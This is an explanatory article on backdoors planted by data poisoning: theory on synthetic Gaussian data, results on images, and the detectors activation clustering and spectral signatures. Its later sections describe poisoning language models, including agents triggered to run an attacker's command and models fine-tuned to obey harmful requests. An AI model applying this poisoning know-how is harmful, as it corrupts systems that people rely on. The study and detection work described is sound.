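# Backdoors in neural networks trained on simple synthetic data, and detecting them from internal representations

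## What a backdoor is and why it is studied on artificial data

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a neural network that changes the network's output only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves as its users expect. An attacker usually plants the rule by altering some of the network's training examples. Almost anything can serve as the trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a colour tint across a photograph, or one word in a sentence. Backdoors are also called "Trojans" (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Backdoor Learning*), a term used in the names of several programmes and tools.

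Researchers first demonstrated a backdoor in a deep network in 2017. Since then they have looked for ways to tell whether a network contains one, and many have done this by examining the numbers its neurons produce. Much of this work uses small networks and artificial data, such as points in a plane or made-up sequences of words. These networks have no practical use, but they are useful for study because the researcher knows exactly which rule each one was trained to follow.

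### Networks, layers and training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability.

A neural network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Layer i computes aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where a₀ is the network's input, wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's weights and biases, and φ is the nonlinear function. A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input. A neuron's output is called its activation, and the vector of all activations in a layer is that layer's internal representation of the input.

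A neural network learns its behaviour from a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step to shrink the gap between its answers and the labels. The developer then measures accuracy on a validation set, which contains examples held back from training. Nobody writes rules such as "a red octagon means stop" into the weights, so the trained network contains no readable rules, and a hidden rule is stored in the same weights as the legitimate ones.

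### The stop sign and the sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the field its standard example in *BadNets* (2017). They started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings). They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note into some of the stop-sign images and changed the labels of those images to "speed limit". Then they trained a well-known image-recognition network, with its design unchanged, on the altered collection.

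Most of the vocabulary of the subject fits onto this one case. The yellow square is the trigger. An altered image, with its square and its false label, is a poisoned example. Stop signs are the source class, the one to which a triggered input really belongs, and speed limits are the target class, the one to which the backdoor assigns it. Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target class. Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small pictures of a bomb and a flower as triggers:

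| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, and with the flower trigger it even rises slightly. Accuracy on speed-limit signs changes more. A user who compared accuracy class by class with a network without a backdoor might have become suspicious of the one with the bomb trigger. But a user who pays someone else to avoid training a network probably wouldn't have another one for comparison.

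The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that a physical object, as well as a digital edit, can be the trigger.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

This literature considers two kinds of attacker, who differ in how much of the process they control. The first can alter only the training data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) assume an attacker of this kind, such as a dishonest data curator or crowdworker, who can change some training examples and their labels but not the training process or the final network. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical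 Perspective*.

The other attacker delivers the finished network. In the version Gu and colleagues describe, the user sends an outside trainer a specification (how many layers, how large, which nonlinear function) and gets back a set of weights. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on private validation data clears some threshold. As long as the network passes, the trainer can poison the data, change the training settings or write weights in by hand. Li and colleagues observe that a cloud platform that trains a network to order has slightly less freedom, because users would notice if it changed the network's structure. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) adds attacks through software libraries and hardware.

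This distinction matters for detection because an attacker with access only to the data cannot directly control how the network represents the poisoned examples, while an attacker who runs the training can influence this. Wang and colleagues mention one attack that adds a term to the training objective to control the distance between the representations of clean and triggered inputs. A detector's success against the weaker attacker is therefore little evidence that it will work against the stronger one.

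Retraining a network does not always remove its backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that classified American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish ones. The trigger still reduced the network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, the trigger reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2%.

Defenders differ as well, mainly in what they have to work with:

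- **The training data.** If there are poisoned examples, they are somewhere in the pile. The defender can run every example through the network and look for a group that behaves oddly.
- **The network and a few clean inputs.** This defender has never seen the trigger. Wang and colleagues list the usual options: try to reconstruct the trigger, remove neurons that seem to serve it, or screen new inputs as they arrive.
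- **Reference models.** These are other networks, known to be clean or known to be backdoored, from which the defender can learn what is normal. The American government's TrojAI programme, whose results Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report, supplied them in bulk.
- **A clean earlier version of the same network.** Many networks start life as a public, general-purpose network that somebody adapts to a new task. A defender who can obtain the original can subtract its weights and examine only what changed.

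Published detection rates are hard to compare without knowing which of these each method needed. Access to reference models is an especially strong assumption, because someone has to train them and they have to resemble the suspect network.

### What artificial data offers

The first advantage of artificial data is that the researcher knows the planted rule. Photographs and real text contain accidental regularities that networks pick up. Reese and colleagues give the example of pictures of cows, which tend to have grass in them. A network can come to rely on the grass, and an outsider can exploit that reliance much as if somebody had planted it. When a detector flags a clean network trained on photographs, it may have found a real weakness of this kind, or it may be wrong. Artificial data removes much of this doubt because the researcher wrote the process that generated it, though the network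 may still have learned things the researcher doesn't know about. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassifications.

Artificial data also lets researchers use small networks, which are easy to train in large numbers. Two training runs on the same data produce different networks if they start from different random weights, so comparing one clean network with one backdoored network shows very little. Researchers need many of each to separate the effect of the backdoor from chance. TrojAI gave detector builders 1,000 image classifiers for a round in June 2020, but only 12 networks for a large-language-model round in April 2024.

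When data has only two coordinates, researchers can also plot every training example, colour the plane by the network's output and see where the backdoor lies. Some artificial cases are simple enough to solve exactly, so clean accuracy and attack success can be calculated from formulas rather than measured.

Researchers repeatedly use four kinds of artificial data. The simplest is a pattern of dots in two colours on a plane, with a small region where the attacker has planted the wrong colour. Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2020), in *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks*, built a web page where users train tiny networks on such patterns.

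Theorists favour Gaussian data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) starts with two Gaussian clouds of equal size, one centred at μ with the label +1 and the other centred at −μ with the label −1. The attacker takes a fraction π of the +1 cloud, called the poison fraction, shifts each of its points by αv and relabels them −1, where v is a unit vector and α is the trigger strength. The training data then form three clouds, and at π = 0.01 the poisoned cloud holds one example in 200. A defender who sorts the data by label deals instead with the label contamination ε, which is the share of poisoned examples among all those with a given label. For the −1 label, ε = π/(1 + π), which is nearly π when π is small. When the classes are unequal in size, ε and π can differ greatly.

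Seddik and Seddik solve this model exactly for a single neuron with a quadratic term. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for linear models on similar clouds. They compare their predictions with experiments that use small photographs and a standard 18-layer network.

Generated traffic signs come closer to a practical task. For its early rounds, TrojAI made images by combining a street photograph with a traffic sign, and added a coloured polygon as the trigger in the poisoned images. The designers could set conditions for the trigger as narrowly as they liked. In some networks the polygon worked only on one class of sign, and in others only at a certain spot or in a certain colour.

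The fourth kind uses language-like sequences instead of images. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, trained a network of 338,000 parameters to predict the next word in sequences without grammar, drawn from 250 positive and 250 negative words. In a clean sequence, positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative words. In the 3% of sequences that are poisoned, a positive trigger word such as "love" makes every word after it negative. The data has no classes in the strict sense, but the backdoor works the same way, and it is easy to measure by counting how many of the network's ten most likely next words are negative. For a full-sized language model, Lamparth and Reuel needed a second network to judge whether the output was toxic.

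MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is often used alongside artificial datasets. Gu and colleagues acknowledge its reputation as a "toy" benchmark. It is simple, but people wrote the digits, so results on MNIST are a first step away from artificial data.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A backdoored network performs well on clean inputs, which are what a validation set contains. Gu and colleagues tested this on MNIST for all 90 pairs of source and target digit, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and for some pairs it was lower. The clean test images could not have triggered the backdoor by accident, because the team had checked that this corner is always dark in the original images.

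The Gaussian clouds show why the damage can be so slight. Without poison, the accuracy of the model that Seddik and Seddik solve is Φ(S), where S is the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between them, in units of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a poison fraction π, the accuracy is Φ(S) plus a term of order π², with no term linear in π. The poison shifts the neuron's output in proportion to π, but it moves the two clean classes by opposite amounts relative to the decision boundary, so to first order in π the mistakes added on one side cancel those removed on the other. Halving a small poison fraction therefore cuts the change in accuracy to about a quarter. The result assumes one idealised neuron and unlimited training data, so it does not explain the MNIST figures, but it is consistent with them.

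A tester would struggle to find a backdoor by trying out triggers. Chen and colleagues note that only the attacker knows the trigger and that the space of candidates is enormous. For example, there are more than 15 billion ways to choose four pixels to brighten in a 784-pixel MNIST image.

Detection therefore needs a signal other than clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about which to use. Chen and colleagues hold that poisoned examples and genuine members of the target class receive the same label for different reasons, and that this difference is visible in the activations. Bajcsy and colleagues hypothesize that a backdoored network uses its neurons more fully than a clean one. Reese and colleagues, drawing on TrojAI, favour examining the weights directly or, especially in larger networks, reconstructing the trigger. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)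 challenges all of these approaches by describing a way to plant a backdoor in a random first layer while keeping the weights statistically indistinguishable from honest ones.

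## How a trigger in the training data becomes part of the network

A poisoned example's label contradicts everything in the input except the trigger, so a network can learn that label and still get other examples right only if it responds to the trigger. Training therefore tends to strengthen the weights that detect the trigger, even though no part of the training algorithm is designed to find triggers. How strong these weights become depends on how many examples the attacker poisons and on the trigger's size and direction.

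### The poisoning procedure

On two Gaussian clouds, planting and testing a backdoor takes four steps:

1. The attacker picks some training examples from the source class. With 5,000 points in the +1 cloud and a poison fraction of 0.01, that means 50 points.
2. The attacker shifts each of them a distance α in the direction v and changes its label from +1 to −1.
3. The developer trains on the whole collection with the usual algorithm and settings.
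4. The experimenter measures clean accuracy and the attack success rate on fresh points.

The baseline for the attack success rate is how often a classifier trained on clean data gives +1 points the label −1. It mislabels some of them because they lie on the wrong side of the boundary. If each cloud's centre lies 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint, this happens to 6.7% of them, so an attack success rate of 7% means that the attack has had almost no effect. The baseline rises if the trigger points from the source cloud towards the target cloud, because a long enough shift moves a point across the clean classifier's boundary. Seddik and Seddik do not count that as a backdoor. They state their main results for triggers at right angles to the line between the clouds, after rescaling the data so that the noise is equal in all directions.

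### Length and direction in two dimensions

Wang and colleagues varied the trigger's length and direction on two Gaussian clouds in a plane, centered at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Each cloud has variance 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. They used 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%. Unlike the procedure above, theirs altered points from both clouds and gave all the altered points the label of the right-hand cloud. The trigger was a shift of length 1, 3 or 5 at an angle of 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees, where 0 degrees points left, away from the target cloud, and 180 degrees points right.

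The experiment used kernel smoothing, which predicts a point's label by averaging the labels of nearby training points. The team tested each combination on 1,000 new points and repeated the experiment 20 times. Longer triggers reduced errors on both triggered and clean inputs. The angle strongly affected the error on triggered inputs, which was lowest at 90 degrees. It had less effect on the error on clean inputs, which was highest at small angles.

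The positions of the points explain this pattern. A shift of 3 to the left moves points from the right-hand cloud into the middle of the plane and points from the left-hand cloud further left. Many poisoned points then lie among clean left-hand points with the opposite label, and averaging over neighbours blurs the two. The clouds are so flat that a vertical shift of 3 is more than four standard deviations. It moves the poisoned points into an almost empty region where nearly all their neighbours carry the target label, so the learner can fit them without changing its answers for either cloud.

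The simulation produced a backdoor with kernel smoothing, which is not a neural network and has no internal representation, so backdoors do not depend on anything peculiar to neural networks. A flexible learner will acquire one if the poisoned points lie far enough from the clean ones.

Wang and colleagues also proved bounds on both kinds of error. Each bound includes the share of clean points that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class centre, measured along the trigger's direction. This share shrinks as the trigger gets longer, and shrinks fastest when the trigger points in the direction in which the data vary least. For Gaussian data, the trigger length needed for a successful attack grows as √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from a hundred examples to a million multiplies the required length by only about 1.7.

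If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction will work. Gu and colleagues' bright pixel is a trigger of this kind, because it sits in a corner that is dark in every MNIST image. These results assume that the poisoned share of the training set stays constant as the set grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when that share becomes very small.

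### How poison switches on a detector

Seddik and Seddik take up that case with a model small enough to solve exactly. Their data are the three Gaussian clouds described earlier, and their network is a single neuron that computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and answers +1 when f(x) is positive and −1 when it is negative. The first term, with the constant c, is an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term takes the input's position along a direction u, squares it, and multiplies it by half the curvature β. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label, over an unlimited supply of poisoned data.

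The geometry depends on S and T. S is again each clean cloud's distance from the midpoint, in units of the noise. T converts the trigger's strength to the same units, so a trigger of strength α moves a point by αT. If the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, T is one divided by that standard deviation.

Without poison, training sets β to exactly zero. The clean clouds are mirror images of each other, so squaring a position gives the same range of values for both classes, and the squared term is no help in telling them apart. The poisoned cloud has no mirror image. It lies far out along v, and all its points carry the label −1, so a large squared position along v becomes evidence for −1. Training responds with a negative β. When u lies along the trigger, the curvature for small π is

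β ≈ −π · (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)) · (αT)².

The neuron now contains a trigger detector, which pulls f(x) towards −1 for any input far out along v. An ordinary least-squares fit changed β from zero to a negative number because the data included the poisoned points, without the attacker editing β directly.

The linear term also responds to the trigger. Its weight along v is proportional to π·αT, and the trigger displaces an input by αT, so the term's effect is proportional to π(αT)². The squared term has a curvature proportional to π(αT)², which is multiplied by (αT)², so its effect is proportional to π(αT)⁴. The squared term therefore dominates when the trigger is large compared with the noise.

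This works only if u overlaps with the trigger. If u is at right angles to it, β stays at zero and the neuron is just a linear classifier. A random, frozen u does little better when the number of dimensions d is large, because its average squared overlap with the trigger is only T²/d. Seddik and Seddik use this contrast to distinguish fixed features from learned ones. With fixed features, the network's internal representation hardly changes during training and only a linear readout adapts. With learned features, the representation also adapts to the data. Their model uses an idealised version of this, in which u points at the trigger from the start.

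Real training would have to find that direction by itself. To test this, the pair let a standard optimiser adjust u along with everything else, with S = 1.5 and π = 0.1. The optimiser settled on a direction with 95% of the maximum overlap for a displacement of 4, and 64% for a displacement of 16. By their analysis, the squared term dominates once the overlap exceeds π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 56% here. The overlap for the larger trigger is only slightly above that threshold. The threshold is lower for rarer poison, at 32% for π = 0.01.

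With either kind of learner, clean accuracy is protected only in the average over the two classes, where one class's loss cancels the other's gain. With S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, the source class loses 0.28 percentage points of accuracy and the target class gains the same amount. Even a tester who knew the exact clean accuracy would need more than 30,000 test examples per class for that shift to exceed two standard errors.

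### What rarer poison costs the attacker

An attacker who poisons fewer examples needs a stronger trigger to compensate. Seddik and Seddik call the smallest strength that reaches a given attack success rate, as a function of π, the budget curve. When π is small, the attack success rate is

Φ(−S + q · (1 + 2S²)/S),

where q runs from 0 (no effect) towards 1 (the most the poison can do). The two kinds of learner differ only in q:

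- With fixed features, q = e/(e + 2), where e = π(αT)².
- With learned features, q = r/(r + 4), where r = π(αT)⁴.

To keep the success rate constant as the poisoned fraction π falls, the attacker has to keep e or r constant. The required trigger strength therefore grows as π^(−1/2) with fixed features, but only as π^(−1/4) with learned ones. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong with fixed features and about three times as strong with learned ones.

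As an example, take S = 1.5, T = 1, π = 0.01 and a target success rate of 50%. The expression inside Φ must then be zero, so q = 1.5 × 1.5/5.5 ≈ 0.409. With fixed features, this gives e ≈ 1.38 and α = √(1.38/0.01) ≈ 11.8. With learned features, it gives r ≈ 2.77 and α = (2.77/0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 4.1. These formulas are approximations for small π, but the exact solution at the same two strengths gives success rates within two percentage points of 50%. The gap between the two learners widens as the poison gets rarer:

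| Poison fraction π | Strength needed, fixed features | Strength needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 37 | 7.3 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 12.9 |

Because T = 1, these strengths are measured in standard deviations of the noise. An attacker can spread a strong trigger over many coordinates so that each changes only slightly. In a 784-pixel image with equal, independent noise in every pixel, an evenly spread trigger of strength 11.8 shifts each pixel by 0.42 standard deviations, and one of strength 4.1 shifts each by 0.15.

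The attack success rate stays below 100% however strong the trigger is. In the limit of rare poison, the ceiling is Φ((1 + S²)/S), or 98.5% in this example. It is the same for both kinds of learner, though learning features makes it easier to approach. The ceiling exists because the clean classes fix the neuron's weight along the line between them, and noise along that line keeps a few triggered points from being classified as the target class.

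The pair checked the two exponents by fitting models to 10,000 sampled points, for poison fractions from 1% to 36%. The measured slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4. For the three image collections in this test, they sampled from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the images, so the agreement confirms the algebra and the finite-sample behaviour more than it tests the theory on real images.

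They also compared learned and fixed features directly on MNIST, with 3s and 8s as the classes, π = 0.01 and α = 1. The attack success rate was 0.97 with learned features and 0.15 with fixed ones. But the two classifiers also differed in clean accuracy (0.97 against 0.85), which is equal for both in the theory. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the trigger detector with the effect of a better classifier.

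The synthetic data give a fairer comparison, since clean accuracy was 0.93 with both learned and fixed features. At π = 0.01 and α = 5, the attack success rate was 0.70 with learned features and 0.33 with fixed ones. If T is 1 there too, the exact formulas give about 0.68 and 0.14, so the theory fits the learned-feature result well but underestimates how easily the fixed-feature model can be backdoored. The finding that learned features make a backdoor easier to plant seems well supported, since a neural network also needed a smaller trigger at every poison fraction when its features could adapt. The size of the effect outside the idealised neuron is less certain.

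### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

In the budget curves, a stronger trigger always helps the attacker. Flynn and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since the attack success rate in their model peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines.

The two studies differ mainly in the strength of the trigger at test time. Seddik and Seddik test with the same trigger strength they used in training, whereas Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger constant and vary only the training trigger. Flynn and colleagues have in mind an attacker who can digitally exaggerate the trigger in the training data but must later use a sticker of limited size.

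Unlike the quadratic neuron, Flynn and colleagues' classifier is linear and has a penalty on large weights. They assume that the number of training examples is comparable to the number of dimensions, while the quadratic neuron has unlimited data. They also measure poison as a share of the whole training set, which is half of π when the classes are equal in size.

For a squared loss, Flynn and colleagues find that the classifier's weight along the trigger direction has the form

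(weight along v) = aα / (b + cα²),

where a, b and c are positive and do not depend on α. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(b/c), and then falls roughly as 1/α. The reason is that the fit only needs to bring the output for poisoned examples close to the target label. That output depends on the weight multiplied by the displacement, so when the displacement is huge, a tiny weight is enough. A test input with a modest trigger then meets that tiny weight and hardly moves. With the logistic loss, which is more common in practice, the mechanism is similar: once the poisoned examples lie far on the correct side of the boundary, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so training has little reason to add weight along v.

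With unlimited data, no weight penalty, equal noise in all directions and small π, Flynn and colleagues' formula reduces to the trigger weight in Seddik and Seddik's fixed-feature model. This weight peaks at αT = √(2/π), which is about 14 when π = 0.01. If the attacker in the worked example can show only a trigger of strength 11.8 at test time, training with the same strength gives an attack success rate of about 50%, while training with a strength of 100 reduces it to 14%.

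The peak also appears when the network learns its features. In the exact solution for the quadratic neuron, the curvature β is largest at αT = (4/π)^(1/4), or about 4.5 when π = 0.01, and shrinks beyond that. An attacker with a small test trigger would therefore weaken the attack by exaggerating the training trigger past this point.

Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in an 18-layer network trained on two classes of small photographs. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, and they averaged the results over 25 runs. The theory does not cover such a network. The result is therefore evidence that the pattern extends beyond linear models, but it does not establish that the cause is the same.

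Poisoning a larger share of the training data can also weaken the backdoor. In the squared-loss model, it increases the weight along v when the training trigger is weak, but reduces it once the trigger is strong enough.

### Why clean accuracy can rise with trigger strength

In the same experiments, clean accuracy rose as the training trigger got stronger. A poisoned example with a very weak trigger is nearly the same as a source-class example with the wrong label. Such examples contradict the clean ones and reduce the weight that the classifier puts on the real difference between the classes. A strong trigger lets the classifier fit the poisoned examples by using the trigger, so the weight on the real difference recovers.

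This recovery improves accuracy only when data are limited. With unlimited data, scaling down the useful weight does not move the decision boundary, as long as the weight along v is negligible. Limited data add random errors to the weights, and a larger useful weight reduces the relative effect of those errors. For a linear classifier trained on the photographs, with about one dimension for every three training examples, Flynn and colleagues attribute 20% of the output variance to these errors. The quadratic neuron has no such errors, which is one reason the trigger hardly changes its clean accuracy.

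Figures from Wang and colleagues fit this account. They put a square patch on photographs from the same collection and raised its pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255. Clean accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.93, and the attack success rate rose from 0.87 to 0.99. One would expect the attack not to weaken here if the test patch grew brighter along with the training patch.

Within this range of models, therefore, poisoned examples harm clean accuracy most when their triggers are too faint for the network to learn much from them.

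### Directions in which the data barely vary

All three theories predict that triggers work better along directions of low variance. Wang and colleagues derive this from the separation between poisoned and clean points. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, the trigger weight at any given strength is largest along the direction of least variance, because the clean data there do little to keep the decision boundary from shifting. Flynn and colleagues found the same tendency in the 18-layer network.

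The budget curves lead to the same conclusion, because the required strength is proportional to 1/T. Seddik and Seddik's formula, T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance of the noise, makes T large along directions in which the data vary least, although they describe it as large where the data already vary. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 along one principal direction and 1 along another, T is 10 for the first and 1 for the second, so a trigger along the first can be ten times smaller. In their experiments, they placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, which by this formula requires the strongest trigger.

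Low-variance directions are common in images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a pattern that makes them differ sharply is unusual even when the changes are small. Wang and colleagues compared four published attacks on photographs and found that three later attacks, including one that warps the image imperceptibly, changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to their normal spread, than the square patch did. A trigger can therefore be hard to see and still be far from the clean data when distance is measured relative to that spread, which is the measure that matters for learning. Detectors based on spectral signatures look for a similar separation inside the network.

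### Counting poisoned documents in language models

The budget curves describe poison as a fraction of the data, but experiments on language models suggest that the absolute number of poisoned examples can matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they used poisoned documents that each consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random word fragments.

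The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random through the training text and trained three models for each configuration, 72 in all. They measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

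Model size alone does not explain the result. For the two smaller sizes, the team also halved and doubled the amount of clean text, and the attack remained about as effective. In another experiment, they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

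Seddik and Seddik present their π^(−1/4) law as a possible mechanism for this finding, but it explains only part of it. The law shows that learned features make rare poison more effective than a linear analysis suggests. The poisoned share fell about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models, and by their formulas the attacker would then need a trigger 4.7 times as strong with fixed features and 2.2 times as strong with learned ones. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger, yet the attack still worked. The quadratic neuron also learns from unlimited data, so it has a fraction of poisoned examples but no number of them, and the law cannot explain why a constant number is enough.

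One candidate explanation is that training happens in steps, which the exact solution leaves out. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with a trigger that makes it switch from English to German. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch. They suggest that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so examples that share an update are partly wasted. If so, clean data between the poisoned examples does little to hinder learning the backdoor, as long as the updates on poisoned data continue. They have not tested this hypothesis separately.

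The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, measured straight after training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the English-to-German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. More complex behaviours can depend heavily on the choice of trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the training text to make an agent run an attacker's command. After clean follow-up training, their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols.

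## The case that poisoned examples stand out inside the network

Chen and colleagues argue that poisoned examples can be detected because the network gives them the same label as clean examples for different reasons, and its activations should reflect the difference. A real speed-limit sign has features that the network has learned to associate with speed limits, whereas a stop sign with a yellow square has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger.

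Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training should widen this difference because the trigger alone strongly predicts the attacker's label. Amplifying the trigger's signal in later layers therefore helps the network fit the training data. Clean and poisoned examples that overlap in the raw input can then lie far apart inside the network. The quadratic neuron of Seddik and Seddik is a small example of this. For a trigger of strength 4.1 (with T = 1), the average output of its trigger detector is about 18 times as large on triggered inputs as on clean ones.

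All the poisoned examples carry the same trigger, so the amplified signal also pushes their representations in the same direction. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), these representations align more with one another than with those of clean examples in the same class, and this creates a dominant direction of variation.

An experiment in *UNIT* (2024) tests whether training separates the groups. In both clean and backdoored networks, the researchers selected the 1% of twelfth-layer neurons that mattered most for triggered inputs, then recorded their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs. The two sets of activations were indistinguishable in the clean network but far apart in the backdoored ones. The clean network also received triggered inputs, so the trigger alone cannot explain the gap.

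### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues turned their argument into a procedure called activation clustering, for a defender who holds the training data:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data in the usual way.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the resulting vectors by label and treat each label separately.
4. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently.
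5. Split the vectors into two clusters with 2-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the points lie as close as possible to the nearer one.

The method includes the fourth step because distances between points become less informative when vectors have many coordinates. Six or fourteen components worked about as well as ten.

On MNIST, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned digit was labeled as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's internal representations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way sorted only 58.6% correctly, worse than the 90% a defender would get by calling every image clean. With 33% of each class poisoned, clustering raw pixels sorted 90.8% correctly. The pixels therefore contained the signal, but when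 poison was scarcer, other differences between the images obscured it.

Activation clustering also found all the poisoned examples in sets of traffic signs and film reviews. In the film reviews, the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a review. The traffic-sign result applies only to heavy poisoning, because the attack failed when poisoned images made up 10% of the class or less.

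The method also worked when Chen and colleagues tested it on a class containing several kinds of image. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the clusters still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. This may be because the network had to distinguish 4s, 5s and 6s from the merged class, but did not have to distinguish 7s from 8s. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned images lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s, and the 7s and 8s were much less separated from each other.

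### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

The 2-means algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether either cluster is suspicious.

The check that takes the most compute is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then classify the images that were left out. The retrained network should give most clean images their training label again, but it should assign poisoned images to their source class. The score is the number of images that receive their training label divided by the number that receive the most common other label, and a score below 1 indicates poison.

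A test that needs less computation measures the size of the smaller cluster. Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, whereas a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The last test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means two clusters describe the class well.

Chen and colleagues ran all three tests on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Poison usually made up 15% of the class:

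| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |
| Share of examples in smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only the retraining score leaves a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes. Cluster sizes can be nearly the same for both. The warning-sign class, with 30% poison, split 29 to 71, and the clean 4s split 30 to 70. The silhouette scores overlap. Two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, while clean classes reached 0.11, and the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Separating poisoned examples from clean ones is easier than telling whether a class contains any poison, so the near-perfect sorting on MNIST overstates what a defender gets from the method without retraining.

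### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for poison along a single direction instead of in clusters. For each label, they compute the representation R(x) of every example, subtract the average R̄, and find the unit vector v along which the results vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix of centred representations). Each example then gets the outlier score

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

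If the poisoned examples form a group far from the clean ones, they add variance along the line between the two groups. This extra variance is the spectral signature. The vector v then points roughly along that line, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

The defender must supply an upper limit on the label contamination ε. For every label, since the defender doesn't know the target class, the method removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as that limit allows. It then retrains the network from scratch. With ten classes of 5,000 images and a limit of 250 poisoned images, it discards 375 images per class and 3,750 in all, at least 3,500 of them clean. It discards just as many when the data contain no poison, so the defender can't tell from its output whether an attack took place.

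### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma that says when the outlier score is sure to work. Suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned group has variance above σ² in any direction, and that the poisoned group makes up a share ε of the label, with ε below one half. The lemma guarantees success if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least

6σ²/ε.

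Detection succeeds if there is a score threshold with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it.

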